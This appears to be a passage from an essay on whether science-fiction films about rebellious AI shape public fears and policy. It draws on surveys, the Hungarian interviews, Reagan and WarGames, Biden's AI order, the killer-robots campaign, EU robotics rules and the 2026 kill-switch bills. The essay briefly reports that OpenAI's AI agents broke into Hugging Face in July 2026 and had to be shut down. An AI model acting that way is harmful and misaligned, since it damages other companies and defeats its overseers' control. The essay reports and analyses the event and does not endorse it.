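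Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, mostly positive at the time, made the menacing films seem exaggerated, and that people kept talking about those films because they are more fun to discuss. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't record what people said in their conversations. The combinations also explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in opinion. Fans who discuss technology a lot might also differ from other fans in another way, such as having jobs that AI threatens.

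Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide who sees what. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors showed some people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterwards, and this understanding was associated with a stronger sense of connection to them. This is nearly the opposite of what critics of science fiction fear, though a film about a robot that hunts people might have a different effect.

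Brewer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that paired pictures of AI with short arguments about it. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw a menacing picture, such as Skynet or the Marvel villain Ultron, with an argument that AI could get out of control. It was highest among those who saw a friendly robot with an argument about progress. A film image may therefore matter mainly when it agrees with the text that accompanies it. For example, a picture of the Terminator could influence readers more above an article about escaped agents than above one about medical scans.

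### What else people worry about

If stories of rebellious machines were the main source of fear about AI, people would probably fear rebellion more than other things AI might do. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, which a market research company carried out for the BBC. Respondents considered eight ideas about AI, four hopes and four fears. They said which ones they had heard in the media or in conversation, how they felt about each, and whether it was likely to come true. The table shows five of the eight. "Concerned" and "likely" count only people who chose one of the three strongest answers on a ten-point scale.

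| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us too reliant on machines and replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make day-to-day life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Strengthen our military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Cater to our desires so well that we prefer it to other people | 20% | 51% | 18% |

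Fear of powerful computers was common, but people worried slightly more about becoming unnecessary or losing touch with each other. People evidently don't need to know a story well to dislike the future it describes, since half were concerned that people might come to prefer AI to human company, though only a fifth had heard the idea before.

Only about a third of people were concerned about smarter weapons, although the trouble in *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Terminator 2* starts when a computer is given control of weapons. If people had taken these plots as warnings, we might expect more of them to worry about the weapons. They may instead have taken away only the ending, in which the computer is in charge.

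### The pictures people think with

There is a stronger case that films supply people's images of AI than that they cause people's fears of it, but how often people mention fiction depends heavily on what a researcher asks. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 14 of the 622 who answered, or about 2 per cent, mentioned fiction. When Brewer and colleagues asked for the first thing that came to mind, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for half an hour or more about the next 50 to 100 years, and 50 of them brought up science fiction unprompted.

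The people in these studies differed in age and nationality, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions they were asked. Describing AI to a friend requires an explanation, and 42 per cent of the British answers gave a reasonable one about computers doing things such as learning or making decisions. People asked about the next century have little except stories to base their answers on. The same person might therefore give a sensible definition of AI and then predict a future like the world of *The Matrix*.

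Even in the American survey, few people named a particular machine. Thirty-five of the 1,936 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet, and ten mentioned HAL or *2001*. "Robots" was far more common, with 554 mentions, but the word could refer to robots in films, factories or homes. People who watched a lot of science fiction were no more likely than others to present AI as dangerous or out of control. In a thesis on how the news presents AI, Obozintsev likewise found that presenting it as progress or as a danger did little to change opinion, although people's own comments drew on killer robots from entertainment.

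The Hungarian interviews show in more detail how the images work. Vicsek and Pinter chose students from outside science and engineering and interviewed half of them in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They first asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked what the students thought would really happen.

Students easily described bad futures, including war against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film title as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were usually either short and vague, such as better healthcare, or very close to the present, such as robots washing the dishes. Some students could describe a good future in detail, but only a few could connect one with a film, and their examples included *Elysium* and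 *Her*, neither of which is entirely positive.

Of the 60 students, 45 said they didn't like science fiction, so most had not picked up these images as fans of the genre. One had never seen *Terminator* but said it influenced him anyway, and people can evidently learn what Skynet did from jokes and internet posts. Only eight students denied that science fiction had influenced them, and seven of those eight referred to it during the interview.

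But people who use a film to describe a disaster don't necessarily expect it to happen. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. The rest mostly thought that films exaggerated real problems, and many put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the gloom and became more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. This could matter when a group of AI agents breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, since people could easily mistake an accurate account of that attack for a film plot.

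Vicsek and Pinter attribute the students' greater ease in imagining bad futures than good ones to a shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, but the interviews can't establish it, because disasters may be easier to describe than improvements whatever the subject. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same students about a technology that rarely appears in films, such as new building materials. If the students also found disaster easier to imagine there, science fiction would be a poor explanation.

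Comparisons between countries also leave cause and effect unclear. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western fiction with Japanese characters such as Doraemon, a friendly robot cat. Cave and colleagues note that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than people in the West about having AI as a friend. Friendly stories may have made Japanese audiences more comfortable with robots, or Japanese writers may have created friendly robots because audiences already liked the idea.

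### Who people think is in control

Loss of control appears often in films about AI, according to an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles presented at a workshop for the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018). The report also says that people's feelings about AI depend on how much control they think there is over it, and that members of the public had expressed the same concern in earlier discussions with scientists. This overlap doesn't show that films influenced the public or the reverse. The report draws mainly on workshops with more than 150 experts, including academics, journalists and policy-makers, who did not measure audiences' views before and after a film.

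In the survey by Cave and colleagues, 61.8 per cent of respondents rejected the idea that they could affect AI's future development. This is different from believing that nobody can stop AI, though the two are sometimes easy to confuse. A retired teacher could be certain that engineers can switch off any computer and still reasonably feel that she has no say in what they build.

The reasons people gave were mostly about other people. In nearly 30 per cent of answers, people said nobody wanted their views, and in about as many they said they lacked the technical knowledge. Some blamed companies that would go ahead whatever the public thought. One person complained that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence". Others thought nothing could hold the technology back, but they seem to have meant technical progress in general rather than a computer resisting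 shutdown.

In the terms of the stories, these people worry more about the sponsor than about the machine. They doubt that anyone will consult them about the switch, which is different from doubting that it would work. Cave and colleagues also found that feeling powerless was unrelated to which of the eight ideas a person had heard. People who knew the idea of computers becoming more powerful than us felt no less able to influence AI than people who didn't. Participants weren't asked whether they had met the idea in a film or a newspaper, but the finding is still evidence against the claim that stories about rebellious machines teach people to feel helpless.

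A poll on kill switches could easily fail to distinguish these beliefs. Suppose pollsters ask, "Should AI companies have to be able to shut down their systems in an emergency?" Most people would probably say yes, because it is hard to argue against being able to stop something in an emergency. In another poll, they might ask whether the Secretary of Homeland Security should be able to order the shutdown of a chatbot that millions of people use at work. Some of those who said yes to the first question would hesitate, especially if they disliked the current government. A newspaper could report either result as support for a kill switch.

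Neither question would show whether people expect a shutdown to succeed. A person might want companies to have a switch because it is a cheap precaution, while doubting that it would help against an AI that had spread to other countries. Who paid for a poll also matters, because a group campaigning for a kill-switch law would have a reason to choose the first question, and a company opposed to such a law would have a reason to choose the second.

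### Films or the news?

People who worry about AI today can point to real systems as well as films. Vicsek and Pinter's interviews suggest that real systems had started to influence people's expectations even before the incidents of 2026. Many of the students they interviewed in 2021–22 had never used an advanced AI system, and some had tried only voice assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or a similar program. They relied less on science fiction when discussing what to expect, and more often raised problems such as misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions.

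Among students who had used AI, some thought that a fluent chatbot made the old films look more realistic, while others thought it showed how far the films had exaggerated. The two groups being compared were made up of different students, so the comparison can't show that any individual's views changed. The interviews ended in February 2025, well over a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so they show what students thought of AI as a product, not as a cause of break-ins.

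The survey by Brewer and colleagues gives another reason to expect news to matter more than films. People who followed technology news almost every day became more favourable to AI between March and autumn 2020 than people who seldom followed it, by a modest margin of about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Watching science fiction had no such effect by itself. Of the 114 news stories the researchers examined from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger, so readers seem to have moved in the direction of the coverage.

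If that pattern still holds, people who follow the news closely may now be moving the other way. In 2026 they could read about AI agents attacking a company, developers pausing their own research and a government forcing the withdrawal of a leading model. But this prediction rests on six-year-old data, and the news also includes a great deal about what AI can do in medicine and mathematics.

Real events shaped the debate about nuclear power. According to the Royal Society, images of the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki dominated the early debate, and accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima kept attention on safety for decades. Some participants in the workshops thought that fear had been useful, because it encouraged the people who built and ran nuclear plants to take safety seriously. AI has had no disaster on that scale, so people have fewer real events to remember and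 may have relied on fictional ones for longer.

The influences of news and film overlap, though. According to Cave and colleagues, British newspapers have used pictures of the Terminator so often that the pictures appear even with fairly harmless stories about AI. Readers of these stories see the news and a film image together. To find out how much the attack on Hugging Face changed opinion, researchers would need answers to the same question from the same people before and after July 2026, along with a record of what they had read and watched. A single poll taken after the attack could show that people were worried, but not what had worried them.

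### How to test beliefs about shutdown

Neither Brewer and colleagues nor Cave and colleagues report asking people what would happen if someone tried to switch off an AI system. The students in Budapest talked about the future in general, and Young and Carpenter asked about weapons. These studies make it less likely that films have a large effect on beliefs about shutdown, but they don't measure that effect.

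A direct test would randomly assign people to watch different films or read a news account. One group could watch *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which every attempt to stop the machine fails, and another *2001*, in which Bowman succeeds. A third could watch *Her*, which has an AI but no struggle over an off switch, and a fourth a film without any AI. To compare fiction with news, a fifth group could read a plain account of how OpenAI shut down its agents in July. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups.

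The questions should be specific enough to have defensible answers. Researchers could ask whether a company could stop a model that runs only on its own servers, whether stopping it would also delete it, whether the company could stop copies that other people had already downloaded, and whether an AI would need to be conscious to resist. They could then tell whether a film had made people more mistaken, not just more pessimistic. They should also ask who can order a shutdown, since viewers who have watched a president or a general give the order may not realise that in the United States the company normally decides.

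The researchers should ask again a few months later, because people may forget a film's details or forget that a belief came from a film. They should also check whether people trust shutdown switches too little or too much. *Colossus* might convince viewers that no switch can work, and *2001* might convince them that one brave person in the right room can shut an AI down.

Even this experiment would have trouble with films that everybody already knows. An adult who has heard about Skynet since childhood is unlikely to change their expectations much after watching another film about it, so a small effect could mean either that films don't affect expectations or that they did so years ago. To avoid this problem, the researchers could commission a short film with an unfamiliar idea, such as a company that shuts down its AI within minutes and then spends a week searching for copies it has missed.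 If viewers were more likely than other people to say that a real company should check for copies, they would have learned something about shutdown from the film that they couldn't have learned from *The Terminator*.

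## Have these stories changed what governments do?

At least one of these stories has changed government policy. President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his senior general whether someone could really break into the military's computers. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on computer security. No comparable evidence links a film to the kill-switch bills of 2026, whose supporters could point to a real attack.

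The influence of films on policy is easy to overstate, because a president can watch a film and then make a related policy for other reasons. A convincing case needs a witness who saw the official act because of the film, and some reason to think the government wasn't about to do the same thing anyway.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

Reagan, a former Hollywood actor, saw *WarGames* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on the weekend it opened, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later, he was at the White House with cabinet members and congressmen (on 8 June, according to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*). He put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot in detail. Then he asked General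 John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

According to BRG's *Nervous System*, people at the meeting struggled not to roll their eyes. Three months earlier, Reagan had urged scientists to build lasers that could shoot down missiles in space, and many had thought that absurd too. But Vessey looked into Reagan's question and reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) writes that the question set off a series of memos and studies, which ended in National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). This classified policy put the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting the country's information systems.

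That is good evidence of influence, because the president asked a specific question, a named general answered it, and official paperwork followed. But New America and MEL Magazine both credit Kaplan for the exchange, so the many retellings shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The government's own experts already knew about the danger shown in the film. According to BRG, people inside the NSA had been warning of such break-ins for some time. The writers had also checked their plot with Willis Ware of RAND, so a defence researcher's warning reached the president through a Hollywood film. A directive might well have come without it. That same summer the FBI tracked down a group of young hackers in Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *WarGames* probably brought the policy forward and gave it a president's backing,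 but the effect didn't last. Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton that official interest "lapsed again".

Reagan's question was broad enough to cover the whole plot, but the answer and the directive were about intruders. By the film's climax, the intruder is on the government's side, and the danger is that nobody can unplug WOPR without starting a war. To learn about kill switches from *WarGames*, an official would have had to ask a different question, such as which other machines would react if someone turned off a command computer.

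### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David before he signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, the order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and told the Associated Press that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) quoted the remark and also wrote that the film's rogue AI, the Entity, "helped inspire" the order.

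Reed claimed less than that. IT Brew (2023) reports that he also said Biden's concern had been building for months, and that the president was particularly bothered by voice cloning and fake pictures of himself. A fuller version of the Associated Press story, carried by News 12, also mentions a fake picture of Biden's dog. Before the order, Biden's science advisers had spent two meetings on AI, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two more.

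The timing is also evidence against the film's influence. It opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. Nine days later, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. At the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris said the administration's work had begun before generative AI drew worldwide attention, according to the transcript of Biden's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023).

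So the order would almost certainly have existed without the Entity, though a film might still have changed a passage in it. The order's definition of the most powerful models mentions the possibility that one could evade human control through deception, which does sound like the Entity. But AI researchers, including Soares and colleagues in 2015, had been writing about that danger for years, and the drafters could have taken it from them. The order's plans for labelling AI-generated material are easier to connect with the fake pictures Biden saw.

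### Campaigners and "killer robots"

Films could also influence governments indirectly, through people who lobby them. In spring 2013, a group of non-governmental organisations that included Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch in Forbes of relying on scare tactics and the "killer robots" label.

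For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events to find out what they did with science fiction. She did this because scholars who wrote about popular culture and world politics had seldom observed the two together. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post from the same research, she says that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers, not from the campaign.

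At a United Nations meeting in May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons. Campaigners made legal, moral and practical arguments, emphasizing "meaningful human control" over the choice of targets. The references to science fiction appeared instead in the press coverage, Carpenter reports in Good Authority.

The campaigners also drew on science fiction. They had chosen the name, and in 2014 their coordinator, Mary Wareham, published articles titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Carpenter gathered from talking to campaigners that they had always meant the label mainly to attract journalists, and she thinks it did. A film image can therefore help put a subject on the agenda even if it changes nobody's mind about it. But one reader of her blog objected that a comic-book name makes a serious issue easy to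 belittle. Carpenter thinks jokes about science fiction can ease tension between people who disagree sharply.

None of this shows that films moved a government to act. The Pentagon adopted its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, months before the campaign launched, and United Nations talks had not produced a ban by the time of Carpenter's study.

### Frankenstein in the European Parliament

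The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster. It also cites the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's short stories and recommends that designers build kill switches into robots, according to Silicon Republic. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017).

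The stories it cites don't contain a kill switch, although it appears to link fiction to one. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would harm someone, and must protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. Such a robot should stop when told to, so it would need a separate switch only if the laws failed or if it wrongly believed that stopping would hurt somebody. Victor Frankenstein has no switch for his creature either, and chases it across the Arctic at the end of the novel.

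European law had required emergency stops on factory machines for years, and these are a more obvious model than fiction. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (Pigman, 2017) reports that Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who led the effort, was worried that Europe was standing by while robots took on a more powerful role, which driverless cars would strengthen further. In the resolution, Parliament only asked the European Commission to propose a law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

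### The kill-switch bills of 2026

When Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, they cited a real event, the attack by OpenAI's agents. Lieu says in a news report on his congressional office's website that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, also cited the attack and endorsed the bill as a "commonsense safeguard", according to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*.

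Other people brought up science fiction. SiliconANGLE's *Lawmakers call for a ‘kill switch’ after rogue AI causes alarm* (2026) remarked that the news might sound too close to Hollywood. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner claimed that science fiction had inspired the bill's supporters.

The sponsors have a good reason not to mention films, since a comparison with *The Terminator* mostly helps people who want the bill to look silly. Their public statements therefore can't show that films didn't influence them. But the critics still need evidence for their claim, such as a drafter who remembers being struck by a film, and the opinion piece contains none.

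The attack can't have prompted the bill either, because the text on Lieu's website is older than Hugging Face's disclosure. The drafters could have drawn on California's 2024 bill and on the shutoffs used in machinery. John Kennedy, who sponsored the rival Senate bill, has reportedly compared his kill switch to the shutoffs on machinery and jet skis. On a jet ski, a cord connects the rider to a switch that stops the engine if the rider falls off.

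If Kennedy's idea comes from the jet ski, that model also has drawbacks as a guide to AI. A jet ski has one engine, which can't be copied to another jet ski. The cord also stops the engine without anyone making a decision, whereas his bill would leave the decision to the company. *WarGames* and *Colossus* exaggerate what a machine might do, but they at least show people hesitating over the switch, or finding that something else depends on the machine they want to stop.

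### Are the rules built on borrowed fears?

Critics of AI regulation make a more general claim about films. Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) argues that relentlessly bleak science fiction strongly shapes how the public and politicians think about AI, and that we are worse off for it. The piece is nostalgic for *The Jetsons*, a television cartoon in which a helpful robot does the housework and people can expect to live to 150.

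Legal scholarship contains a more developed version of the argument. It draws on social science research to claim that stories of rebellious machines encourage audiences to view AI negatively. It then considers proposals for an industry pause, a moratorium set by law, and a federal agency to license advanced AI. It argues that a pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and that licensing might hold back innovation and make companies less competitive. It concludes that policy makers should allow for the distorting influence of science fiction before they decide.

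The objections to licensing and pauses are worth taking seriously, but they don't depend on the claim that films taught lawmakers to fear AI. If licences would stifle innovation, that is a reason to oppose them whether lawmakers' fears came from *Terminator 2* or from OpenAI's own account of the July attack. The claim about films is also weaker than the objections. Surveys and experiments have found little effect from films on the general public's opinion of AI, and even a large effect on audiences wouldn't show that films had influenced the people drafting laws. Reagan's case also counts against the argument. His worry came from a film about a teenage hacker, but when he asked someone who could check, he learned that the real problem was worse.

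In 2013, Carpenter answered a similar charge from McNeal about autonomous weapons. She argues that campaigners channel a concern people already have rather than manufacture one. Her main evidence is the poll in which the phrase "killer robots" made almost no difference to people's answers. Carpenter (2013) adds that American films and television show lethal robots in many ways, so she asks why people bring up the robot uprising in particular when they discuss politics. She suspects they choose it because it expresses a worry they already have about letting machines kill.

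Her poll defends the campaigners better than it defends the films. It shows that hearing the label didn't frighten people further, but not where their concern came from. Someone who had grown up with the Terminator might give the same answer under either wording. Carpenter and the critics of regulation could therefore both be partly right, if campaigners are appealing to a fear that films helped to create decades earlier. The uprising may also be popular just because it is the most exciting of the available stories, rather than because it fits people's worries.

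Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts, like ordinary citizens, draw on fiction because people judge a danger partly by the examples that come easily to mind. There are very few historical examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so people use fictional ones. If he is right, we would expect lawmakers to rely less on films as real incidents accumulate, and the arguments for Lieu's bill fit that pattern.

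Stories about real events may have had more effect on AI policy than any film. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, mentions Frankenstein and HAL, but the case she examines at length begins in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had shocked Americans into a space race, and American writers and officials began to describe a new cold war. In 2021 a commission set up by Congress cited the Go match and recommended large subsidies for making computer chips in the United States, and Congress approved $52 billion the next year.

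Boine's chain of events needs the same scrutiny as Reagan's. Two months is very little time to write a national strategy, although the Chinese government had already had more than a year to consider the first match. Many countries were publishing AI strategies at the time, and Canada's came out in March 2017, before Ke Jie's match. By 2022, Congress was also concerned about a chip shortage that had held up car production for more than a year.
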